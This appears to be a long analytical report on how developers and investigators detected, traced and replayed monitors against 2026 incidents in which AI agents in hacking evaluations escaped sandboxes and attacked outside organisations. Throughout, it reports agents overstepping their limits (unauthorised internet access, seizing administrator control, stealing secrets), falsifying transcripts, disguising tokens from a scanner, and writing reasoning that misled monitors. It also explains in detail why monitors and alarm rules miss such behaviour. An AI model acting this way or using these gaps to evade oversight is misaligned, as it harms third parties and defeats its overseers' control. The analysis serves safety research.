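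Developers could test recall better by planting transcripts of staged break-ins, written by people who had not designed the filter, and counting how many the search returned. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, did something related while building AI reviewers to find faulty test tasks. Natural transcripts contained too few clear faults to work with, so the researchers created some by altering tasks and prompts. They used these only for development and measured performance on natural cases. Planted cases show only how well a search finds the kinds of incident somebody thought of planting.

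### AISI's cheating monitor

AISI set out to measure cheating, which is more common than break-ins. It defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope, or against its rules, that reaches the goal through a shortcut the task was not meant to allow. Examples include searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the evaluation software in case it leaks the answer. An action can count as cheating even if the model did not mean to deceive anyone.

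AISI's monitor is a language model that reads the whole run, both reasoning and actions. It labels the run and the individual actions within it. Reading the actions is essential because GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action in 40 per cent of cases, according to a report on AISI's findings by The Decoder, a technology news site.

AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives. It then ran the monitor on cheating examples that people had identified by hand, to estimate how many it missed.

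AISI sensibly treats its cheating rates as lower bounds, but this holds only if nearly everything the monitor flags is real cheating, since false positives raise the rate. The examples used to test the monitor were also ones that people had managed to spot, so if people and the monitor both miss subtle cheating, the test will make the monitor look better than it is. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand for its published capability results and knows of no model that cheated in them without being caught, but manual review can miss cases too.

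Such monitors vary widely in accuracy. Mohl and colleagues measured theirs by having people grade a sample of flagged and unflagged transcripts, then weighting the grades to represent the whole collection. One fault they looked for, which is close to cheating, was a task that let the agent reach the answer without doing the work. A reviewer based on GPT-5.4 found 70 per cent of these cases and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the sound transcripts. One based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 42 per cent and wrongly flagged 5 per cent. By contrast, Dubois and colleagues built a reviewer for refusals that scored 0.998 on a scale combining precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. Refusals are usually obvious in a transcript, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how well a reviewer would spot a break-in that the agent describes as part of the exercise.

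Measuring recall also takes many confirmed cases. Mohl and colleagues calculate that about 100 would be enough to estimate a recall of 85 per cent to within 8.5 percentage points. If one transcript in ten contains the fault, people must read about 1,000 to find 100 cases. At the rate in Anthropic's July search, one run in 23,500, they would have to read more than two million.

### METR's 44 incidents

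METR published the largest cross-company collection of incidents, its Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, before the summer's disclosures. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. They include agents escaping sandboxes, gaining unauthorised access rights, inventing results and trying to hide what they had done.

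The collection is good evidence that such behaviour was not confined to one developer or one faulty test. Like the aviation reports, it can't show how common the behaviour was without the number of runs searched and the share of real cases found. METR's count of 44 and Anthropic's count of four also can't show which search was more thorough, because METR counted deliberate action against users' wishes, including faked results, while Anthropic counted break-ins at outside organisations. After the Hugging Face attack, METR called on companies to log incidents systematically, which could eventually supply the missing denominators.

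### Estimating what two searches both missed

Investigators can estimate the number of undiscovered cases by running two independent searches and checking how many cases both found. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

Suppose search A finds 40 anomalous runs and search B finds 30, with 24 in both lists. B found 60 per cent of A's runs. If the searches are independent, B should also have found about 60 per cent of all anomalous runs, so the total is about 50. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 40 × 30 ÷ 24. The searches found 46 different runs between them, which leaves about four that both missed.

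Now suppose another 50 anomalous runs contain no web address, and both searches begin by filtering for web addresses. Neither search can find these runs, so the two lists and their overlap stay the same. The estimate is still 50, although the true total is now 100. The estimate is too low whenever the runs that are hard for one search to find are also hard for the other.

Applied to Anthropic's searches, the formula estimates a total of four incidents (3 × 4 ÷ 3), because the July search found three and the large scan found those three plus one more. This estimate, which implies that no incidents were missed, deserves no weight because the searches were not independent. Anthropic built the large scan knowing about all four incidents, and both searches depended on signs of internet access.

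Using reviewers from different companies helps, though perhaps less than one would hope. In the study by Mohl and colleagues, GPT-5.4 missed 30 per cent of the tasks with accessible answers and Sonnet 4.6 missed 58 per cent. If their misses were independent, about 17 per cent of these tasks would have been missed by both, but the actual figure was 25 per cent. Chance could explain the gap, given the wide margins of error, and for two of the other three faults in the study, the rate of joint misses was close to that expected from independent reviewers.

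Using Claude to review Claude transcripts is less promising. Dubois and colleagues warn that AI graders sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models. Anthropic later found that Mythos 5's written insistence that it was in a simulation could convince one of its monitors, also a Claude model, that nothing was wrong.

Network logs would be a better complement to a transcript search, because they record connections regardless of what the agent wrote about them. Anthropic acknowledged in July that it and Irregular could have reviewed both kinds of record more thoroughly. Casar asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments, and whose job it was to read them.

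## Tracing which safeguards noticed and how people responded

Casar's question about whose job it was to read the network logs applies to every warning sign in an incident. Once investigators have found an anomalous run, they can trace what the monitors detected, what people noticed at the time, and how they responded. The transcript records the agent's actions, but investigators also need alert logs, incident tickets, chat messages and staff members' memories to learn what the people supervising the agent decided.

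### Putting both records on one clock

Investigators can list the agent's actions in one column and the alerts and human decisions in another, using the same time zone for both. For each alert, they note what it showed, who read it, what that person concluded and whether they had the authority to act. They record anything discovered later in a separate note. For example, the alert that ended the July incident at OpenAI concerned unusual calls to systems that manage logins and permissions, and responders only later linked it to a hacking evaluation. Describing it in the timeline as an "alert about agents attacking OpenAI" would wrongly suggest that they knew this at the time.

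Staff responses are usually harder to trace. OpenAI ends its technical report with a table of dozens of events, most of them timed to the minute. Two important staff actions, an observation in late May and an on-call decision on 27 June, appear only in the main text, without a time of day. METR's outside investigation doesn't supply the missing details, because it covered 26 June to 13 July and studied the agents' behaviour, not the staff's.

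Published accounts can also disagree. The illustrated timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists the rebuilding of the package service under 8 July. According to the technical report, the rebuilt service was online at 01:16 on 6 July (times in UTC). Agents got back onto the internet through it just after midnight on 8 July. A reader of the timeline might think the repair failed almost at once, but it lasted nearly two days.

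### Five kinds of missed chance

A warning can protect people only if a sensor exists and is running, and someone recognises what it has detected. That person must then tell somebody who can act, and the action must be strong enough. Investigators can classify each missed chance by the first of these steps that failed.

- **No sensor.** Nothing was in place to pick up the action. AISI had no monitor designed to watch its July evaluation as it ran.
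- **Sensor off.** A suitable monitor existed but was not running on this work. OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack.
- **Signal not recognised.** Someone received the signal but took it for something else.
- **Alarm not escalated.** Someone understood the signal but did not pass it to a person who could act.
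- **Response too weak.** The people in charge acted, or chose not to, and the danger remained.

The classes call for different repairs. Another monitor would do little for an organisation whose staff saw the problem and let the run continue.

### OpenAI's early warnings

Agents first reached the internet through OpenAI's package service at 18:24 on 26 May. Around that time, an internal team saw instances of disallowed internet access and an agent using the improvised message board. The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the board or understand its significance. This looks like a warning that nobody escalated, but OpenAI does not explain what the team thought it had seen, so the team may not have recognised it as a warning.

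The next chance came on 27 June, when a security tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which software checks many network ports to find services it can reach. Agents had taken administrator control of the package service at 20:15 the previous evening. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. Even so, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

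The sensor worked that day, and the responders understood much of what it had detected. OpenAI's word "advised" doesn't make clear whether the on-call staff could have stopped the run themselves. If they could, the response was too weak, but if they needed someone else's approval, escalation may have failed.

The package service went down on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised user account, add-ons that could run commands, and altered settings, which together showed that someone had administrator-level control. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They also removed a shared login from new workloads, blocked the known routes and reported the flaw to JFrog, the software's developer. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

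Some of these repairs held for a while. Agents tried to regain administrator access after 9 July and failed until 08:46 on 13 July, when they succeeded through a different flaw. But the block on internet access failed within a day of the restart. Three attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July had failed, but so few attempts were weak evidence that the repair would hold.

More seriously, the responders repaired a software flaw but didn't deal with the agents' habit of looking for flaws. When OpenAI trained the model that drove the later attack, the message board and the internet route were both available. Closing the known routes and restarting the tests gave that model a reason to look for new routes.

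Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer checking whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI had transcripts of the attack, and Hugging Face's investigation found the network name of OpenAI's package service, although OpenAI does not say whether Hugging Face had found it by 17 July. The two companies did not put the evidence together until 20 July.

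| Date | Available signal | What people did | Probable class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw the message board and disallowed internet access | The July incident leaders did not learn of the board | Alarm not escalated |
| 27 June | A port sweep, traced to agents using the package service | On-call staff advised that the run could continue | Response too weak, or alarm not escalated |
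| 5 July | An administrator-level compromise | Responders rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on 7 July | Response too weak |
| 8–13 July | Agents' reasoning about the attack | OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on these evaluations | Sensor off |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's disclosure | OpenAI asked about its own data | Signal not recognised |
| 19 July | Unusual login and permission activity | Responders investigated and began stopping the runs | Caught, after a delay |

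### Calculating the delays

After the rebuild, agents regained internet access at 00:06 on 8 July. The alert that led to the shutdown came at 12:03 on 19 July, a detection delay of 11 days, 11 hours and 57 minutes. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert.

Much of the damage to OpenAI's own systems happened in those last five and a half hours. At 14:43 agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets. They took control of an underlying machine at 15:59 and created a new administrator account at 16:48, which responders deleted about eight hours later. A faster response could have prevented some of this damage, even if detection had taken just as long.

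The delay also depends on when investigators start measuring and which alert they count. The table leaves out the 27 June alert, which led to an investigation but did not stop or restrict anything.

| Unwanted action | First alarm that led to action | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| First internet access through the package service, 26 May | 5 July, 19:50 | 40 days |
| Administrator control of the package service, 26 June | 5 July, 19:50 | 9 days |
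| Internet access after the rebuild, 8 July | 19 July, 12:03 | 11.5 days |
| First internal data taken from a Hugging Face server, 11 July | 19 July, 12:03 | 8.3 days |

Counting the 27 June alert would reduce the second delay from nine days to less than 28 hours. An organisation could therefore report fast detection for an incident that it allowed to continue. It is better to report both the time to the first alarm and the time to the first action that restricted the agents.

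The last two rows of the table also make OpenAI's response look somewhat better than it was. The 19 July alert came from separate activity against OpenAI's own systems, six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs how OpenAI discovered its role, based on a talk the company gave at a security conference. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that this had already happened. None of OpenAI's safeguards had detected the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's infrastructure alone, the discovery could have taken much longer.

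### AISI and Anthropic

AISI noticed its July incident about three days after the unwanted activity began on the 25th. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code it had proposed to a public software project. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines involved within an hour of the alert.

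The alert depended on the agent's use of Tor, which it chose to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. Ordinary visits to GitHub would have been much harder to distinguish from permitted work, because AISI allowed internet access in this test. AISI acknowledges that a monitor built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reassess it quickly enough as models improved.

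A diagram from AISI's technical paper, reproduced by Willison (2026), shows that a GitHub user outside AISI also raised an alarm, publicly warning that the code contained malware. The diagram shows that the agent then argued back, so AISI's run was still going when the user recognised the attack. Because the agent was using false identities, the user had no obvious way of knowing that the warning should go to a British government body.

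Anthropic's sensors did not raise an alarm in any of its four incidents. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began, after finding runs with possible internet access. The incident runs had already ended by then. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents.

| Incident | First alarm | Time to detection | Time from alarm to stopping runs |
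|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the rebuild | Security monitoring tool | 11.5 days | 5 hours 34 minutes to begin |
| AISI, July | General security monitoring | About 3 days | Within 1 hour to finish |
| Anthropic, earliest April case | Review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | 12 to 16 weeks | Run already over |
| Anthropic, January case | Later transcript review | 6 to 8 months | Run already over |

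AISI responded faster than OpenAI. It took an hour to stop every run, while OpenAI took five and a half hours to start stopping its runs. But AISI had an easier job. It had only 122 runs to check, and a malicious code proposal on a public website left little doubt that something was wrong. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and its responders started with an alert about login activity that did not identify the evaluation.

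Anthropic would not have found its cases by waiting for complaints, because the victims it contacted had not noticed anything. It lists several checks that might have exposed the problem earlier, including testing every possible route to the internet before the evaluations and monitoring the logs in real time.

### When one failure disables several safeguards

A common-cause failure occurs when one fault or event defeats several safeguards that are supposed to work separately. OpenAI's incident was nearly a serious example. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the company's cybersecurity monitoring tool. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that this tool had raised the alert.

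OpenAI does not report that agents used those credentials or disabled the tool, which had raised its alarm two hours and 40 minutes before they read the secrets. But an agent that breaks out of containment and finds a monitor's credentials may be able to interfere with that monitor, so containment and detection are no longer separate protections.

The effect can be large even if it happens in only some break-ins. Suppose containment fails in one run in 100, and a working monitor misses one break-in in ten. If the two failures are independent, one run in 1,000 leads to an undetected break-in. Now suppose that agents can disable the monitor before it raises an alarm in a share *s* of break-ins. The chance of an undetected break-in becomes:

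0.01 × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.1)

If *s* is 10 per cent, the result is 1.9 in 1,000, nearly double the original figure, and if *s* is 50 per cent, it is 5.5 in 1,000. In the second case, halving the working monitor's miss rate would reduce the result only to 5.25 in 1,000, so protecting the monitor's credentials would help far more than improving its accuracy.

The package service was another shared weakness. OpenAI gave many research workloads the same login to it, and agents used a flaw to turn that login into administrator access. Agents also used the service to exchange messages and as their main route to the internet. Software access, isolation between agents and internet restrictions all depended on this one program, though a safeguard diagram might show them as separate.

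A shared assumption can have the same effect. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the company and Irregular believed the environments had no internet access. That belief made it seem safe to leave out the production classifiers and led Anthropic to misinform the models about the connection. It may also have made live monitoring seem less urgent. When the belief turned out to be wrong, several protections were missing at once, even though no agent had attacked them.

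### Barriers that held

In AISI's most serious case, an open-source maintainer provided the decisive barrier by refusing to approve the agent's malicious code. When another person tested the code in an isolated environment, the agent briefly gained access to that environment, so the isolation probably prevented a real compromise. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

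Other barriers limited the damage without preventing it. PyPI's security systems removed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package, but only after other systems had installed it. At Hugging Face, one GPT-5.6 agent obtained a server's temporary credentials, but their permissions were too narrow to read the wider system's secrets. Agents running on OpenAI's research prototype reached such secrets by other routes.

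Investigators should distinguish between harm that a safeguard prevented and harm that was avoided by luck. In July an agent replaced a trusted software image in OpenAI's package service with one under its control. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload had used the replacement, but it does not say that a safeguard prevented this. A workload that requested the image while the replacement was in place could have run the agent's code.

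Several of the barriers that worked also belonged to outsiders, who had not agreed to take part in a safety test. The maintainer's refusal is good evidence that careful code review can stop this kind of attack, but no evidence that AISI's own safeguards could have stopped it. The next maintainer may also be less careful.

### Judging responders after the event

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know that an event happened, to see it as more predictable than it was. A timeline of missed warnings encourages this bias, because investigators select the signals connected to the incident and leave out those that turned out not to matter. OpenAI has not published how many other alerts its staff handled in May and June, or how many came from normal activity in hacking tests. An agent might routinely scan ports during a cybersecurity task, so the 27 June alert may not have looked alarming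 at first.

This defence weakens as the responders learn more. A port sweep by a hacking agent is ambiguous, but the responders then discovered that agents meant to work alone were exchanging messages and using a shared service to move through the network. Both facts contradicted the design of the test. By 5 July, responders also had evidence of an administrator-level compromise. They could reasonably doubt that the agents would attack another company, but they had much less reason to assume that the test environment was under control.

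A fairer way to judge the decision would be to give the alert and the facts responders had on 27 June to experienced security staff who do not know the outcome. They would see the alert among others from the same week and decide which runs to stop. The original decision would be harder to defend if most of them stopped this run. If most let it continue, the main fault lies in the rules or training.

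Hindsight can also make a missed action look more effective than it would have been. The Next Web's headline states that earlier signals could have prevented the breach, but OpenAI wrote only that they "could have triggered an earlier response" in its technical report, and "should have" in its blog post of the same day. Stopping the June run alone might not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it came from evaluations OpenAI started on 7 July. The stop would have had to lead to a longer pause or a closer look at the agents' behaviour.

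The late-May observation was a weaker warning, but acting on it might have achieved more. Willison dates the start of training for a new, highly persistent model to 11 June, about two weeks later. This appears to be the model that drove the July attack. If OpenAI had investigated the message board and closed the internet route in May, the model might have had less chance to learn from them. This is a reason to take the May signal seriously, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI could have avoided the attack, because the model could have found other ways to communicate.

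OpenAI blames weaknesses in how it escalated and responded to early signs, and has since introduced clearer rules for both. This explains why the people leading the July incident response lacked important information, but not why on-call staff who knew about the message board thought the June run could safely continue.

Anthropic describes its own approach as a blameless postmortem, a review that looks for faults in the system instead of someone to punish. Staff are more likely to give an honest account if they don't expect to be punished. But a blameless review still has to record what each person knew, what they were allowed to do and why their choice seemed reasonable. OpenAI's report includes the decision made on 27 June but none of these details about it.

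## Testing monitors on the transcripts of past incidents

Most of the monitors that might have caught the summer's incidents were switched off or did not exist yet. Developers can still test them through monitor replay, which means running them on the transcripts of the incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this and concluded that their current safeguards would have caught most of what happened. Those conclusions depend heavily on what information the monitor had access to and what counted as an alarm.

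### How a replay works

A replay has five steps:

1. Choose the transcript. Anthropic tested its monitors on its first three incidents but not on the fourth, which it found later.
2. Choose what the monitor may see. Investigators can show it the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs, or only some of these. To test a live monitor fairly, they also have to hide everything that comes after the action it is judging.
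3. Score each action. The monitor flags an action as unacceptable or lets it pass.
4. Apply the alarm rule, which turns the flags into a decision. One rule might alert a person after a single flag, and another only when flags reach a certain share of the actions.
5. Ask what a block would have changed. The agent in a transcript carries on as if nothing had stopped it. If the monitor would have blocked the 60th action, the rest of the transcript might never have happened.

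The first four steps need only the transcript and some computing time. The fifth needs a new experiment with the agent.

### Anthropic's results

Anthropic tested four kinds of monitor. Its cyber classifiers screen customers' use of its models for hacking and can end a session at the first flag. Auto mode, a setting in its coding product Claude Code, checks each action the agent proposes before it runs, unless a rule already allows it. If auto mode blocks an action, the agent sees the reason and can try something else.

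The offline monitor, covered in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), is a Claude Opus 4.8 model instructed to look for misbehaviour, followed by a filter that removes false positives. Anthropic built it mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage but also relies on it to catch unusually reckless actions. The fourth monitor runs live, and Anthropic built it after the incidents to block attempts to escape a test environment.

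| Monitor | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Stopped at the start | Stopped at the start | Stopped at the start |
| Auto mode | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 55% of actions | Denied 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor, with the agent's reasoning | Flagged about 1% of actions; probably missed | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack; caught | Caught; no rate given |
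| Offline monitor, without the reasoning | Flagged about 50% of actions | Not reported | Flagged nothing |
| New live monitor | Caught; no rate given | Caught; no rate given | Caught; no rate given |

The cyber classifiers' perfect record is less impressive than it looks. All three versions Anthropic tried triggered on the instructions, within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise. When Anthropic scored only the agents' actions, each version flagged more than 40 per cent of the turns in each transcript, including many before the agent reached the internet.

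The classifiers would therefore have stopped the exercise whether or not the agent later went out of bounds. This is good evidence that customers would struggle to carry out such an attack with a model that has these classifiers. But a monitor that stops every hacking exercise is no use for supervising such exercises. OpenAI's finding that its deployed cyber safeguards would have flagged the models' output on ExploitGym has the same limitation, because ExploitGym consists entirely of hacking tasks.

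Auto mode's results are more informative because they differ between incidents. Anthropic counts the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 incidents as caught and the internal model's incident as mostly missed. Anthropic suggests that the internal model's run looked unusually like a regular capture-the-flag exercise, which auto mode is instructed not to block.

### How the agent's reasoning affected the offline monitor

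In its reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly and wrongly wrote that the internet it had reached was a simulation. The monitor, which saw this reasoning, had to work out whether the agent was publishing a malicious package on the real PyPI, which would be an attack on strangers, or on an imitation PyPI, which might be part of a hacking exercise.

The task instructions supported the same conclusion, since they stated that there was no internet access. But when Anthropic removed the reasoning, the flag rate rose from about 1 per cent to about 50 per cent, even though the monitor could still see the user's messages. The reasoning was therefore the main cause of the low flag rate. Many of the agent's actions, such as looking for an email provider, were fairly innocuous in themselves, so a flag rate of 50 per cent doesn't mean that the monitor missed half of the attack.

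Anthropic has other evidence that the agent's reasoning was biased, but the agent's writing would have misled the monitor whether or not the agent believed it. This happened even without any attempt to evade oversight that Anthropic could find, so an agent that was trying to fool the monitor might mislead it more effectively.

For the internal research model, the reasoning had the opposite effect. The monitor flagged nothing from the model's actions alone, perhaps because the transcript gave little sign that they had harmed anyone. It caught the incident because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it. According to Anthropic's timeline, the model began breaking into neighbouring systems around action 772 of about 1,330 and recognised a real company at action 1,238. If that recognition triggered the flags, they would have come more than 460 actions after the break-ins began.

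The agents that attacked Hugging Face were easier to catch from their reasoning. METR found that they realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, and OpenAI describes its models as highly explicit about their attempts to deceive the scorer. A monitor that does well on those transcripts could still fail on an agent like Mythos 5, which explained in its reasoning why nothing was wrong.

An obvious remedy is to run the monitor twice, once with the agent's reasoning and once without, and raise an alarm if either run flags the transcript. This would have caught all three of Anthropic's incidents, but it would use more computing and produce the false alarms of both runs. It would still miss an agent whose actions look ordinary and whose reasoning makes them seem justified, as was the case with the internal model for most of its attack.

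### Why 19 flags might not raise an alarm

Anthropic judged that the monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, but it does not spell out why. The verdict is puzzling at first because the run had 1,881 actions, so a flag rate of 1 per cent means about 19 flags. If each action had an independent 1 per cent chance of being flagged, the chance of no flags would be 0.99 to the power of 1,881, or about six in a billion.

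One likely reason is the second-stage filter. If the filter had an independent 50 per cent chance of discarding each flag, the chance of it discarding all 19 would be only about two in a million. But the filter may well have read the same reasoning as the first stage. If it had a 90 per cent chance of accepting the simulation story as a whole, it would discard every flag at least 90 per cent of the time, however many there were.

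Such errors are correlated, meaning they have a common cause, so a longer run gives the monitor more actions to read but few extra chances to get the answer right. Suppose it reviewed 100 runs like this one. In 98 it accepted the agent's story and flagged nothing, and in the other two it rejected the story and flagged half the actions. The average flag rate would still be 1 per cent, but the monitor would catch only two of the 100 runs, whereas it would catch nearly all of them if its errors were independent.

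The alarm rule could also explain the verdict. Alerting someone after every flag is impractical in runs this long, because a monitor that wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless actions has an 85 per cent chance of raising at least one flag in a harmless run of 1,881 actions. The table compares three invented rules at that error rate, again assuming independent errors.

| Alarm rule | Mythos 5 with reasoning, about 19 flags | Mythos 5 without reasoning, about 940 flags | Chance of a false alarm in a harmless run of the same length |
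|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 flag | Alarm | Alarm | 85% |
| At least 5 flags | Alarm | Alarm | 4% |
| At least 5% of actions | No alarm | Alarm | Almost zero |

The five-flag rule looks best here, but false flags tend to cluster too. A monitor that wrongly flags one step of a permitted attack will probably flag the next ten as well, so the real false-alarm rate could be far above 4 per cent. And if harmless hacking runs typically attract flags on 1 per cent of their actions, 19 flags would be normal, and counting flags would not single out the Mythos 5 run.

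A replay can also overstate how well a monitor would have performed, because it gives the monitor the whole transcript. According to rud.is, the offline monitor read only 0.2 per cent of the traffic that included the cyber incidents behind the higher risk rating in Anthropic's August report. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the attack on the real company took about 150 actions, and the monitor flagged about half of them in the replay. If it had read a random 0.2 per cent of individual actions, it would have had only about a 14 per cent chance of reading at least one of the roughly 75 flagged actions. Anthropic has since extended its offline monitoring to nearly all internal use of agents.

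### What a block would have changed

Auto mode's denial rates describe runs in which none of its denials took effect. A real denial would have changed what the agent did next, and so the rest of the transcript. The 66 per cent figure for Mythos 5 therefore doesn't mean that the agent would have completed a third of its attack.

To find out what the agents would have done after a block, Anthropic used a technique called resampling, restarting them from points where auto mode would have denied an action. Mythos 5 often tried to get around the block with a simple variation, which auto mode also blocked. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company and went back to gathering information. The internal model rarely continued its attack after a block, but auto mode seldom blocked it. Anthropic ran only a limited number of these experiments and can't say how often Mythos 5 would have got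 through.

Auto mode also asks the user for approval after three denials in a row. If denials occurred at random at the rates in the replay, the first three in a row would come after an average of about seven actions for Mythos 5 and 11 for Opus 4.7. For the internal model, the average would be more than 3,000 actions, over twice the length of its run. Real denials probably cluster, so the wait could be much shorter. A run may last more than a day, so someone also has to be available at any hour to answer the request.

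Agents can also learn from being blocked. When a scanner stopped OpenAI's long-running model from sending an authentication token, the model disguised the token. The agents in the Hugging Face attack could have posted what they learned from blocks on their message board, and one agent's failure could then have helped hundreds of others. Replaying transcripts one at a time can't show this kind of sharing.

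A large group of agents is easier to notice than a single agent, but harder to block. If a monitor had only a 1 per cent chance of catching each of the 700 agents in the attack, and its errors were independent, it would have a 99.9 per cent chance of catching at least one. A blocking system would have to stop all 700, because any agent that got through could share the credentials it found.

Developers can observe such reactions by running the task again with the safeguards on. OpenAI did this for its long-running model, using a small set of internal environments where the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the model's misaligned actions, though OpenAI published no rates. It judged all the misses to be low severity. It cautioned that the model would not necessarily misbehave in the same way each time, partly because it could not recreate the environments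 perfectly.

Some of the misses may have been minor only by luck. In one, the model tried without a good reason to log in to other OpenAI employees' machines, but failed. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. A monitor has to judge an action before its outcome is known, so a fair severity rating would consider what the action could have done.

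### OpenAI's claims about the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI also ran two monitors on transcripts of the Hugging Face incident. One was auto-review, the Codex mode in which a second model checks tool calls. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. OpenAI does not say how many transcripts it tested or how it chose them. This result also does not show whether auto-review would have caught the few steps the attack depended on, such as the upload of the malicious dataset.

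OpenAI's stronger claim is that its current chain-of-thought monitoring, had it been running in July, would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned about what they were doing. But OpenAI does not specify which activity would have triggered the page, and what the page could have prevented depends heavily on that.

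| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt package service |
| 8 July, 16:01 | The new message board starts |
| 9 July, 08:30 | Agents first run code in the application of a Modal customer |
| 9 July, 18:59 | Agents begin storing files in a customer's account at the unnamed hosting company |
| 10 July, 04:38 | Latest time for a page a full day before the breach |
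| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first returns internal data |

If a monitor had paged staff when agents first accessed the internet, staff would have had more than three days to protect Hugging Face, and might have been able to protect the other two organisations as well. A page on the evening of 9 July would also fit OpenAI's claim, but by then agents had already broken into the Modal customer's application.

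Staff would also have had to act on the alert. In June, responders investigated an alert and let the run continue. OpenAI now expects staff who are paged to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Replaying a transcript can test the monitor that pages staff, but not whether they would follow this rule.

No outside investigator has confirmed these claims. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside the scope of METR's investigation. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, which could affect a replay that relied on those transcripts. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed reached the logs its monitors use.

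### Monitors built with hindsight

The most confident claims are about monitors that the companies built or expanded after the incidents. Anthropic built its live monitor to detect agents that aggressively probe or escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gain internet access, which is close to what had just happened. Anthropic's report that the monitor reliably catches this behaviour shows that it works as intended on known examples. The report is much weaker evidence that the monitor would catch the next incident, which may look different.

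The problem would remain even if nobody deliberately tuned a monitor to pass. People who have read the transcripts know which clues mattered and will naturally mention them in the monitor's instructions. OpenAI similarly acknowledges that its own reviews of past training and evaluation runs became better at finding this kind of behaviour "with the benefit of hindsight".

Anthropic did not build its cyber classifiers or auto mode for this kind of failure, so their results are less open to this objection. Auto mode still mostly missed one of the three incidents. Three incidents is also a very small sample. Even if an untuned monitor caught all three, and the incidents were independent, the 95 per cent lower bound on its recall would be only about 37 per cent.

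*Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog commentary by thezvi, raises a similar objection about Anthropic's list of eight ways a misaligned model could cause catastrophe. It argues that having an answer to each counts for much only if the eight are a "held out test set" of threats that Anthropic had not specifically prepared for. The same standard suits monitors, because their developers can always prepare for an incident that has already happened.

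### The missing false alarms

Neither company published a false-alarm rate with its replay results. The results are hard to interpret without one, because a monitor that flagged everything would pass every replay. False alarms appear to be a serious problem. Anthropic does not use its cyber classifiers or auto mode in hacking tests because they flag too much. OpenAI describes the first safeguards for its long-running model as deliberately conservative, and has been adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

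If auto mode's 55 per cent denial rate covers the whole transcript of the Opus 4.7 run, it would have denied about 1,140 of the run's roughly 2,070 actions. Only about 150 actions belonged to the attack on the real company. Even if auto mode had denied all of those, it would also have denied about half of the remaining actions, most of which were against the practice target that the agent was supposed to attack. Auto mode would have stopped the attack on the real company largely by obstructing the whole exercise.

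Even much lower false-alarm rates matter when a monitor pages people. One false alarm per 100 harmless runs would produce about 200 false pages in a test with 20,000 runs, enough to tempt staff to dismiss alarms too quickly.

### What a held-out test would look like

In a held-out test, developers would fix the monitor's instructions, alarm rule and access to the AI's reasoning before anyone tried it on the test cases. Someone who had not worked on the monitor would choose those cases, including incidents from other companies.

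Anthropic already has some suitable transcripts. They include its fourth incident, for which it has not reported how its monitors perform, and the three other runs in which Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, although these runs resemble the one it studied. AISI's July transcripts would be a harder test because the agent had internet access by design. A monitor could not rely on unexpected connections as a warning sign and would have to detect the attack from what the agent did online. In September, Anthropic still planned to assess these transcripts.

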